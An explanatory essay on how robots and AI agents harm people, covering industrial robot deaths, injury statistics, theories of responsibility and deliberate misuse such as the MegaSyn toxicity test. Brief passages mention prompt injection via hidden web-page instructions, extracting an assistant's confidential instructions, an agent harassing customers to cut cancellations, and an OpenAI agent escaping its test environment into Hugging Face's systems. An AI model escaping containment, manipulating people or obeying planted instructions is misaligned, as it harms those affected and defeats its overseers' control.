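# How designers of robots and AI agents are expected to anticipate accidents and deliberate misuse

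## How robots and AI agents come to hurt people

Robots and AI agents are intelligent systems, meaning they choose their actions based on what they sense or what someone tells them. A robot acts physically, in a factory or on a street. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or using websites. Because no person approves each action, much of the work of preventing harm has to happen during design. Courts, regulators and safety engineers expect designers to anticipate both accidents and deliberate misuse.

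### The death of Robert Williams

Robert Williams, aged 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant stored its castings in a machine five storeys high, where one-ton carts with mechanical arms moved them on and off the shelves. According to trial testimony reported in The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), the machine had been giving workers apparently wrong figures for the number of parts on the shelves, so Williams was given the job of climbing onto a rack to fetch parts by hand. The family's lawyers said the machine had also been working too slowly. On 25 January 1979 (the appeal court's opinion gives the 26th), the arm of one of the carts hit him in the head while he was on the rack. The machine kept running, and nobody found him for half an hour (Layne, 2023, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*). His death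 was reportedly the first time a robot killed a human (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023, *Robots Are Already Killing People*).

The family and the manufacturer disagreed about what protection was missing. The family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), Litton, whose division built the machine, said it had supplied a lockout system to keep the machine from moving while someone was inside. Litton also said that Ford had let Williams in with the lockout off and without the training Litton provided. On either account, the carts could move while a man stood among the shelves, and his presence did not trigger any device to stop them.

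A jury found Litton liable for negligence and for breach of implied warranty (the unstated promise that a product is fit for its purpose) and awarded the family $10 million. Litton denied that its equipment was at fault, settled for less, and then tried to recover the money from Ford. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court refused because the family had sued Litton for Litton's own fault and Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such a loss. The Michigan Court of Appeals had already explained why manufacturers will seldom win such claims. A manufacturer owes workers a duty not to put a defective product on the market, while an employer owes them supervision and instruction, and an employer's broken promise to train its staff does not excuse the manufacturer.

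Two deaths soon afterwards involved machines that did have guards. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, describes how Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence in 1981 instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the robot's power. He accidentally started the arm, and his colleagues did not know how to turn it off. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal instead of using the gate, which would have stopped the robot, and the back end of the machine crushed him. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. The guards, and the second man's training, did not prevent these deaths because each man had an ordinary reason to take a shorter way in.

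### How many people robots have killed

The best count of deaths at work involving robots in the United States is 41 from 1992 to 2017. Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. In 32 of the 41 cases, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. Of the 17 cases where the record described the maintenance, 12 involved minor tasks (clearing jams, cleaning sensors or troubleshooting). Much as in Williams's case, the person who died had often gone in to deal with a machine that was not working properly.

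The count is probably too low. The census had no separate code for robots, so a death was counted only if its short description contained one of Layne's search words, and the list lacked some plausible ones, such as "manipulator". Early descriptions were also less detailed than later ones. The census covers only people who die from injuries at work, so it leaves out passers-by and everyone who survived. An agent that harms people only through a screen would hardly appear in it.

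Six years before Layne's study, Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reported that NIOSH researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne counted over a period two years longer. The most likely explanation is that the earlier count used a broader definition of a robot, since Layne notes that no unambiguous definition exists. NIOSH has since adopted the lower number, and its page *Robotics in the Workplace*, updated in October 2026, still gives 41.

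Newer figures exist for injuries:

- Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims in one state, about 54 a year. Some 85% involved medical care only or a week or less off work. The category is wide, and a fifth of the claims came from overexertion, such as straining a back while handling robot parts.
- Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that US employers filed between 2015 and 2022. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* they call for guards and for collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, and they single out finger amputations as the injury to reduce.
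- In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

These numbers are small beside the 5,070 fatal work injuries of all kinds that the United States recorded in 2024, according to J. J. Keller's *Workplace fatalities fell 4 percent in 2024 as overdose deaths declined* (2026). Robots may be becoming safer, but this is hard to confirm because none of these studies has the number of hours that American workers spent near robots, which is needed to calculate a rate. In Ohio, yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Nationally, deaths held steady at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while the number of industrial robots installed in factories worldwide rose from about 50,000 a year to about 400,000.

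### Three sources of harm

Harm from an intelligent system can start with a bug, a situation nobody planned for, or a person who wants to do harm.

A bug makes a system behave differently from how it was designed. Suppose a company uses an agent to check a competitor's prices, and a bug makes the agent repeat every failed request without limit. The competitor's servers slow down for everyone.

Unintended harm can also come from a system that works as designed. In one death that Layne describes, a worker was removing a piece of debris from an automatic laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed the worker. A vehicle that stops for an obstruction and moves off once the way is clear is following its program correctly, but the designers had not provided for a person standing in the way at that moment.

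Deliberate misuse occurs when someone uses a system intending to cause harm or not caring whether they do. For example, a fraudster might use an agent to court hundreds of lonely people at once and ask them for money. This can happen even when the agent works perfectly.

Urada meant no harm when he climbed over the fence, but he used the machine outside its intended use, meaning the purposes, people and conditions for which its developer made it. Engineers call this reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended use that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour. It belongs with accidents, and a designer can often predict it by watching how people work.

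These sources of harm can combine. Williams climbed the rack because of a false count of parts, which seems to have been a bug. The Michigan Supreme Court called the machine that struck him "malfunctioning", but the faults in the reported testimony concern the count and the speed of work, so the cart may well have been making an ordinary trip. Correcting the count would have removed one reason for entering the racks, but the carts would have remained just as dangerous to anyone who entered for another reason.

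Designers have to look for each source of harm in a different way. Testers find bugs by comparing what a system does with its specification. A forklift can meet its specification and still hurt someone, so designers also have to consider the places where a machine will work and the people around it. Misuse is even harder to anticipate, because a person who wants to do harm can study the safeguards and change tactics.

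### The same injury from a careless or a malicious operator

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) classifies the harm that AI agents initiate, first by the intent of the operator, the person or company that builds and deploys the agent. It then sorts harm the operator did not seek by where the failure began, and harm the operator sought by target.

| Operator's intent | Class | Example |
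|---|---|---|
| Did not seek harm | Failure in the agent | An agent with the task of keeping customers starts to harass them |
| Did not seek harm | Failure by the operator | A misconfigured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour |
| Did not seek harm | Failure from the environment | Hidden instructions on a web page make a browsing agent leak data |
| Sought harm | Systems | An agent probes a company's servers for weak points |
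| Sought harm | Individuals | An agent runs romance scams or harasses a former partner |
| Sought harm | Collectives | One person runs hundreds of false personas on a forum |
| Sought harm | Shared resources | An agent harvests a website for resale |
| Sought harm | Other AI systems | An agent tries to extract an assistant's confidential instructions |

An AI agent can harass people by accident or through deliberate misuse. For example, a company might tell its agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that messages that make customers feel guilty work, so it sends more of them, in harsher terms. Someone else might use an agent to torment a former partner. The customer and the former partner may get much the same messages and suffer the same distress, and neither can tell from the messages what the sender wanted.

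The two cases still pose different problems for the designer. A company that never wanted to harass anyone will probably welcome a warning and correct the agent's instructions, but a vengeful operator will ignore the warning and look for a way round any control. A cap on how many messages an agent can send to one person would help in both cases, provided it sits in a part of the system the operator cannot alter.

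This taxonomy classifies cases only by the operator's intent, which creates two problems. When an outsider plants hidden instructions on a web page, the case counts as unintentional because the agent's operator is innocent, although the attacker meant harm. For a designer, this is deliberate misuse by a third party. The other problem is the indifferent operator, who notices the harassment and leaves the agent running because cancellations are down. Chocron and colleagues define a benign operator as one who does not seek the harmful outcome, so this operator would count as benign. Under the wider definition given above, indifference is enough to make the case deliberate misuse. Harm can also occur without anyone intending or knowingly allowing it, as when an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

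### Developers, deployers and users, and the difference between hazard and risk

Accounts of who could have prevented an injury usually involve three roles. The developer designs and builds the system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it tasks. In the Flat Rock case, Litton was the developer and Ford was the deployer. Many people whom a system can hurt, such as a pedestrian in front of a delivery robot or the recipient of a scam call, hold none of these roles.

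With AI agents, the roles often overlap or split. A hobbyist who writes an agent and runs it at home is developer, deployer and user at once. More often, one company supplies the language model and another builds an agent around it, so the agent has two developers. What each can reasonably foresee depends partly on the information it has. Chocron and colleagues note that a vendor hosting a model sees the text going in and out and the account responsible, but not what the agent then does in the world. The operator chooses the agent's objectives and tools.

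A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions around it are unfavourable. Risk is a measure of how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. At Flat Rock the hazard was that the carts could move while a person was in the racks. It existed every time somebody climbed up with the power on, even if they came down unhurt. The risk depended on how often people climbed up, how often carts passed and how heavy the carts were.

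The distinction affects the choice of safeguard, meaning any feature or procedure that makes harm less likely or less severe. A lockout that keeps the carts from moving removes the hazard while it is on. A warning noise leaves the hazard in place but lowers the risk if the worker hears it and has room to move away.

### The order of the work

Designers and their employers begin by assigning responsibility for each part of the system, partly to avoid what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be blamed. They then describe the intended use and the ways ordinary people are likely to stray from it. They use this description to look for hazards. Next they consider who might misuse the system on purpose, and record those people's aims, abilities and likely methods in a threat model. They choose safeguards and estimate the residual risk, which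 is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. They test the system, with some testers playing the attacker, and decide whether to release it. After release they monitor it, report incidents and make corrections. They often return to the description of use after an incident, such as a worker climbing a fence to save a minute, because it shows them how people treat the machine.

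## Deciding who answers for what

Robert Williams was already dead when Litton and Ford argued over who should have kept the carts still, and each could plausibly say what the other was supposed to do. Engineers and their customers can settle such questions before anyone builds the machine, but they first need to be clear about what they mean by "responsible", because the word has several meanings.

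### Four meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of the word, and an early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applied them to computers. The Flat Rock case illustrates all four:

- Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as Ford's as employer and Litton's as manufacturer.
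- Causal responsibility means having brought something about. The cart was causally responsible for Williams's death, as a storm can be for a shipwreck.
- Liability responsibility means having to pay for a harm or accept punishment for it. The jury placed it on Litton.
- Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand what the rules require, reason about it and control one's conduct accordingly. The managers at both companies had it, and the cart did not.

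A nurse who switches on a faulty robot helps cause the injury that follows, but she may not have neglected any duty and may not owe anyone compensation. Role responsibility is the most useful of the four kinds of responsibility before an accident, because people can act on their duties in advance.

Liability usually depends on fault, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg broke into three conditions. The person's act must have caused the harm. The act must have been faulty, meaning that it made harm unduly likely, through intention or negligence. And the harm must be of the kind that the fault made likely. An engineer who skips the brake tests on a delivery robot is at fault if it runs someone over, but skipping those tests doesn't put the engineer at fault if the robot's battery catches fire.

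Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever have capacity responsibility. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models cannot have it, because a system that generates text by sampling probable next words makes no commitments of its own. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) leaves the possibility open for future systems that can also think morally. Designers can divide the work without settling this. Even if they leave a duty to the robot, they still need a person to answer for whether it performs that duty.

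### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm done by computers, each of which gives designers a different excuse. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits these barriers for machine learning.

Nissenbaum called one of them the problem of many hands. The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes, according to the encyclopedia's current entry, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023), included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these failings might have been harmless without the others, so everyone involved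 could blame someone else. Feinberg's conditions show why designers can do this so effectively. The programmer commits the fault, but the operator presses the key that sets off the harm, and neither alone seems to meet all the conditions.

Machine learning increases the number of people who may be responsible for a harm, since a company may build its product on a model that another company trained without a particular use in mind. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem. Someone is not necessarily less at fault because others are at fault too.

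Another excuse is that bugs are inevitable, which makes an injury sound like something nobody could have prevented. Machine learning has made this excuse more respectable, because every useful model makes some mistakes. Suppose a program for detecting skin cancer is right 94% of the time, as its makers promised. If it misses a patient's cancer, the makers can say that such errors were expected. If the patient replies that an average does not excuse a particular missed cancer, they can call that miss a bug. Either way, the makers leave out that somebody decided 94% was good enough for patients. What counts as inevitable also changes over time. An early self-copying "worm" spread across the internet much faster than the programmer who released it had expected, an explanation few people would accept from a programmer today.

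People also blame the computer, because it is often the last thing to act before the harm and does work that a person used to answer for. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a bullet for a shooting. The designer benefits when an investigation stops at "computer error", because it never reaches the people who wrote and tested the program.

The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for damage. Some vendors also cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors, so they control much of the evidence about their own systems.

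The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's early entry adds poorly stated norms as a further barrier, and it seems to underlie the others. Nobody can tell an innocent bug from a negligent one without an agreed standard of testing, or identify which of the many people involved failed in their duties unless those duties are listed.

### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum thought that people could overcome these barriers. Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, made a more radical claim in 2004. He argued that some machines would leave nobody to blame even if everyone involved were careful and honest. The argument of Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, runs as follows:

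1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they have control over it, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, because you know how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
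3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use. Its manufacturer cannot predict what it will do, and cannot read what it has learned from the numbers inside a neural network. If it learns by trial and error, it has to make errors.
4. Often the operator cannot supervise it either, because it has more information or acts too fast. Nobody could direct sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower by hand.
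5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.
6. Society will not give up such machines, because it needs them for tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis. It therefore faces a responsibility gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a robot pet that learns galloping saves battery power and then gallops into a small child. He asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible.

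Although the manufacturer could not have predicted that collision, it could have predicted that a robot free to change its gait would sometimes move fast in homes with children. A speed limit that the learning process could not alter would have dealt with the danger, even if nobody knew what the robot would learn. Step 3 shows that designers lose control over particular actions, but step 5 requires that they lose control over whole kinds of harm. Matthias rejects statistical predictions because they do not guarantee an error-free machine, but engineers have never had such a guarantee for brakes or cables. Step 6 is also hard to apply to a toy.

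Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he writes that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may be no safer lift to sell. But most of a designer's responsibility lies in the decision to sell.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an aircraft, under the control of an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and he looked for someone to put on trial:

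- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, however, the army accepted the risk. And the more the aircraft decides for itself, the more its programmers resemble the parents of grown-up children.
- The commander resembles an officer who fires long-range artillery knowing that some shells will stray. Sparrow accepts this comparison for existing weapons. He thinks it fails for a weapon that truly chooses its own targets, because the officer would then take the punishment for a choice he did not control.
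- The machine is no better a candidate, since punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer.

Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape his commander's control but too young to bear the blame. Matthias leaves society to work out new moral and legal practices, but Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because in a just war someone must be able to answer for the deaths.

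*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the gap to AI agents, arguing that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But complete control is a very high standard. Employers don't have it over their staff, and people still expect them to answer for whom they hire and what work they assign.

### A gap that people choose to open

In Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman argue that if nobody can answer for a machine, it is because people decided to deploy it without knowing how it will behave and without any practice that assigns responsibility for it. Engineers will understand a learning system at some level even when they cannot predict each action. They and their customers have to judge whether it is reliable and safe enough for the task. Johnson and Noorman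 want responsibility settled early in development, because the design may later rule out some ways of dividing it. For example, a team that wants to trace accidents has to build in a recorder.

The reply succeeds when Matthias's argument is used as a general excuse. Specific people decide to release a product on a specific date, with certain information available to them. If they knew that the machine was unpredictable, they had to weigh that too.

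It is less convincing on how much blame they deserve. A commander who sends out an unpredictable weapon is responsible for sending it, and may have been reckless. But recklessness is a lesser wrong than deliberately killing prisoners, and nobody has been held responsible for the killing itself, so this part of Sparrow's argument still holds.

Another difficulty is that a careful decision can still end in a death. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2025) starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to shrug off the death as bad luck. The parents may ask him to explain what happened, and he owes them a reply. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who causes a type of harm they had a duty to guard against, whether or not they were at fault.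 When a driverless vehicle kills someone, the people who may owe an answer include its software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. On this view, too many people are responsible, and the practical problem is how to deal with them all.

Kiener's account fits how decent people behave after an accident. It is harder to apply to someone far from the event, such as a compliance officer, because it requires that the person caused the harm. Kiener also accepts that a short reply beginning "I did my best, but I failed" may be sufficient, though a grieving family might well want more.

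*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of teams of people and robot swarms, sets out four responsibility gaps distinguished by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, only one of which concerns blame. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain a decision to those it affected, no public body that explains itself to citizens, or nobody with the awareness, ability and motivation to prevent the harm. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues that AI creates no gap in blame but does create gaps in accountability and in active responsibility for preventing harm. That seems right for most products. The people who released the system are usually easy to find, but they may be unable to explain what it did, and its operators may not realise that preventing harm was their job.

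Others deny that AI has created any new problem. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces to either the problem of many hands or the older puzzle of how groups act, depending on how one understands the agency of AI. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage, arguing that a system either can bear responsibility or cannot, and that if it cannot, all responsibility stays with designers, deployers and operators, each with their own duties.

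A harder case for all of these views is an agent with no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. Johnson and Noorman could reply that a person chose to build it that way, which is true but gives the victim nobody to approach. Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owners don't come forward. A court might likewise seize the agent's funds. That could compensate the victim if the agent had any money left, but someone would still have to be able to switch it off.

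### Rules for people who build and deploy

Several groups have tried to turn the principle of human responsibility into working rules. *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (Miller, 2011) traces one attempt to a workshop in March 2010, which led to a short document known as The Rules. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf report in their paper on The Rules and trust that more than 50 people from nine countries had signed it by the time they wrote, and that ordinary users as well as professionals were invited to sign.

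Under The Rules, people who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are responsible for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with one another and with anyone who knowingly uses the artifact. No one's responsibility shrinks merely because more people are involved, which directly addresses the problem of many hands. Signatories also agree to consider the setting in which people will use the artifact and not to deceive users about its effects.

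In 2009, the roboticist Robin Murphy and the engineer David Woods proposed three laws of responsible robotics as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws. Asimov's laws bind the robot, whereas the first of Murphy and Woods's laws binds the people who deploy it. They may do so only if the robot and the humans working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The other two laws concern design. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles, so a hospital robot might stop for any visitor but accept delivery orders only from staff. It may protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly.

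The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018. The code calls for extraordinary care in identifying and reducing the risks of machine learning. If a system's makers cannot reliably predict its future risks, they must reassess them often as the system changes in use, or not deploy it.

The three sets of rules differ most on systems whose behavior nobody can predict. The Rules tie responsibility to foreseeable effects, so a developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen what a learning system did. The Association's code rules out that argument because it requires developers to keep checking an unpredictable system or hold it back. Murphy and Woods would also stop the deployment of a robot that fell short of the highest standards, but a new kind of robot may arrive before anyone has written standards for it. None of the three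 has strong enforcement. The Association's strongest penalty is expelling a member, and many developers never joined.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

A division of duties can be unjust if it gives the most dangerous ones to the person with the least power. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

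One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots then lost control of the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish points out that years of flying with automation had given them little practice at flying manually, which they suddenly had to do. Similarly, one of the Therac-25's operators testified that the machine produced so many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to safety, that she had grown used to them. She failed to notice when it was set to overdose a patient.

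Companies can also avoid responsibility by blaming the operator. Cooper and colleagues describe how manufacturers accuse users of misusing a product whose interface or expected use was unclear, and give accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, an Arizona court convicted the safety driver and no one else.

The way an investigator describes an accident may also affect who gets blamed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants judged invented cases where an AI system led to harm. When a case included a developer, participants held the human user less responsible, but their view of the AI hardly changed. An accident report that leaves out the developer might therefore push blame towards the operator even if everything in it is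 accurate.

Operators can still be at fault. A fair test is whether they had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses the term "nominal responsibility" for cases in which a person is formally responsible but has no real authority to intervene. Designers can look for such cases in advance by asking what each person could do in the few seconds before an accident.

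### Duties for a hospital delivery robot

Johnson and Noorman use a hospital robot to show how duties spread beyond the people who operate it. The following invented allocation develops their example for a hospital that buys a robot to carry medicines and linen between the stores and the wards.

| Who | Duties |
|---|---|
| Design engineers | Learn how staff use the corridors; test the robot among beds, trolleys and visitors; record what its sensors miss |
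| Manufacturer | Decide whether the robot is ready to sell; tell buyers its limits; collect accident reports from every hospital and act on them |
| Hospital | Check before buying that the robot fits its procedures; train staff; name someone who can withdraw the robot from service |
| Ward staff and porters | Use the robot as trained; stop it if it looks dangerous; report near misses |

The engineers work for the manufacturer but have their own row, because otherwise the company could overrule a worried tester without leaving a record. The ward staff's list is deliberately short. If the hospital also told the night nurse to "supervise the robot" while she looked after twenty patients, it would be setting her up as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

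Gaps in a table like this become obvious only when someone follows an event through it. Suppose builders put up a temporary ramp outside the X-ray department on a Saturday, and it is too steep for a loaded robot.

| What has to happen | Who could do it | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Record that the ramp is there | Builders, buildings office | Buildings office |
| Tell the technician who looks after the robot's map | Buildings office | Nobody |
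| Mark the ramp as closed to the robot | Technician, manufacturer | Technician |
| Stop the robot if it heads for the ramp | Anyone nearby | Ward staff and porters |

The technician could change the map in a minute but doesn't know about the ramp, and the buildings office, which does, has never heard of the map. The manufacturer's manual probably contains an instruction to keep the map up to date, without naming anyone to do it. Unless the buildings office tells the technician about the ramp, preventing an accident depends on a porter being in the right corridor at the right moment.

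The hospital could fill the gap by adding a line to its permit for building work, so that no work starts until the technician has confirmed the change. It should also ask who covers for the technician at weekends, since otherwise nobody may be responsible for confirming changes until Monday. If both sides refuse a duty, *Closing the Responsibility Gap* suggests choosing between them by looking at who had the necessary control and who expected to benefit. Here that points to the hospital and the manufacturer rather than the porters.

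The manufacturer also has to be frank about what the staff can achieve. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents, recommends that builders and deployers state what human oversight exists, what it can and cannot do, and which failures remain. The statement should include how far this robot travels after someone presses the stop button.

Organisations that skip this exercise tend to discover the missing duty through an incident. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compared six open-source software projects' rules on code written with AI. Four made "the contributor" responsible and did not provide for non-human contributors. Then an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library, which rejected it. Matplotlib was one of the two projects whose rules covered autonomous agents. The rules of SymPy, a mathematics library, did not, and in February 2026 a contributor pointed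 this out and proposed an amendment. By 7 May the project had closed the proposal without adopting it, leaving the question open.

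## Why designers should plan for deliberate misuse, and where that duty stops

A hospital can divide up duties for a delivery robot because everyone who is given one wants the robot to arrive safely. A thief who wants the medicines inside has no such duties and would ignore any he was given. If he robs the robot, he is most at fault, so its designers could reasonably ask why they should have to plan for him.

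### The argument for precautions

The case for planning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who adds to other people's power to do harm ought to reduce that harm, if they can foresee it and can reduce it at a reasonable cost.
2. Some deliberate misuse of intelligent systems meets these conditions.
3. Designers therefore owe some precautions against deliberate misuse.

Pharmacists already plan for deliberate misuse. They keep some medicines behind the counter, even though any poisoning would be the poisoner's crime. People expect them to limit the harm that their own trade makes easier, but not to fight crime in general.

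Each condition in the principle exempts some designers and manufacturers from the duty. A paper-clip manufacturer adds almost nothing to a burglar's abilities. The engineers who designed telephones in the 1950s could not have foreseen scam calls from a computer that imitates a relative's voice. A car maker knows that some bank robbers will escape by car, but it can't stop them without making cars worse for everyone else.

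Added power is the hardest condition to judge, because it depends on what people could already do. An agent that breaks into computers gives a novice far more new power than it gives a professional hacker. Designers should also consider the severity of the harm, and take more care over a small increase in someone's power to kill thousands than over a large increase in their power to send junk mail.

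Foresight is less demanding than it sounds. As with Matthias's galloping robot pet, designers need to foresee only the kind of harm.

Some misuse clearly meets all these conditions. In July 2026 a language model carried out an entire ransomware operation, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand money. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes this as the first documented case. The model did work that had previously required skilled people. Designers had been warned, since OpenAI had reported a year earlier that attackers were looking into hacking with language models. Precautions were also affordable, because the large companies that host models already monitor them for abuse. Happe and colleagues point out that attackers can get round this monitoring, but it only has to reduce the harm for the argument to hold.

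### A drug-discovery model turned towards poisons

Designers can miss an obvious misuse if nobody asks them about it. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, designs possible medicines with an AI model called MegaSyn. The organisers of a 2021 Swiss arms-control conference invited the company to speak about how people might misuse such technology. To prepare, Fabio Urbina and his team ran a test in which they steered the model towards toxic compounds instead of away from them. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

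The team published the result in 2022 as a warning and withheld the details of its approach. It had made none of the substances, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The most useful part of the paper for other designers is probably its admission that "the thought had never previously struck us." The team had spent decades using computers to improve human health, and people in its field received no training in thinking about misuse. Even the company's earlier projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not led the team to consider it.

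Critics doubted that the test had revealed much new danger. Chris Bassil, in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, pointed out that a promising molecule is a long way from a usable weapon, just as it is from a usable medicine. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, wrote that the world already had plenty of chemical warfare agents. Both criticisms are about how much power the model added, and they seem fair, since the new molecules' toxicity was only predicted. But the team still failed to foresee the danger. Experts had overlooked it for years, until one question from an outsider and one night of computing exposed it.

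Urbina's team recommended that companies offer such models through a controlled online service, and that the field set up a hotline for reporting anyone who uses them to develop poisons. In July of the same year, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) returned to the subject in a one-page letter, *A teachable moment for dual-use*. ("Dual-use" technology can serve both helpful and harmful ends.) Three years later, in *Nature Biotechnology*, Wang, Zhang and Bedi were still urging developers to build safeguards into generative biology tools. They suggested watermarks, protection against users who try to talk a model out of its restrictions, and "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge from a model. They also wrote that these methods needed more research, so companies could not simply buy them ready-made.

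### Calls to look ahead

Other researchers had asked designers to think about misuse several years before the MegaSyn test. After a workshop in Oxford, 26 of them published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a long survey of the dangers. They argued that AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". A drone that delivers parcels needs much the same abilities as one that delivers explosives, and software that finds security flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

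Brundage and colleagues expected AI to reduce the work that crimes such as fraud require. A fraudster used to choose between sending one crude message to a million people and spending days on a convincing message to one person. AI removes much of that trade-off by writing a personal message to each of the million. It may also make some people more willing to attack, because they can stay anonymous and don't have to see the victim.

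They advised researchers and engineers to let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and to contact the people who could prepare for a harmful application as soon as they foresee one. They also wanted AI developers to borrow methods from computer security, especially red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. They recommended that policymakers work closely with technical experts, and that both groups bring in more outsiders. Part of the reason was a vicious circle that participants had described at the workshop, in which researchers avoided the subject for fear of damaging their field's reputation, and this made policymakers more likely to write bad rules.

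In one invented scenario, an assassin pays cash for an ordinary cleaning robot and hides a bomb inside. The robot follows a ministry's own robots, which are the same brand, into the building and cleans alongside them until it recognises the finance minister. The manufacturer can't know what a buyer will hide in a robot, but it could give its robots a way to recognise the rest of their fleet and report any robot that doesn't belong to it. This would cost little and would also help a customer whose robot had entered the wrong building by mistake.

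Not every engineer accepts this responsibility. Project Ploughshares' *Unintended consequences and malicious uses of AI* describes a 2018 conference where researchers presented an algorithm for identifying gang-related crimes. When audience members asked about possible harms, such as wrongly labelling someone a gang member, one presenter replied, "I am just an engineer," which the audience did not take well. In a survey of software developers that Project Ploughshares cites, 47.8% said the people creating AI were most responsible for the social issues around it, while 27.9% named governments and regulators. The question covered social issues in general, so the answers are only loose evidence of what developers think they owe victims of deliberate misuse.

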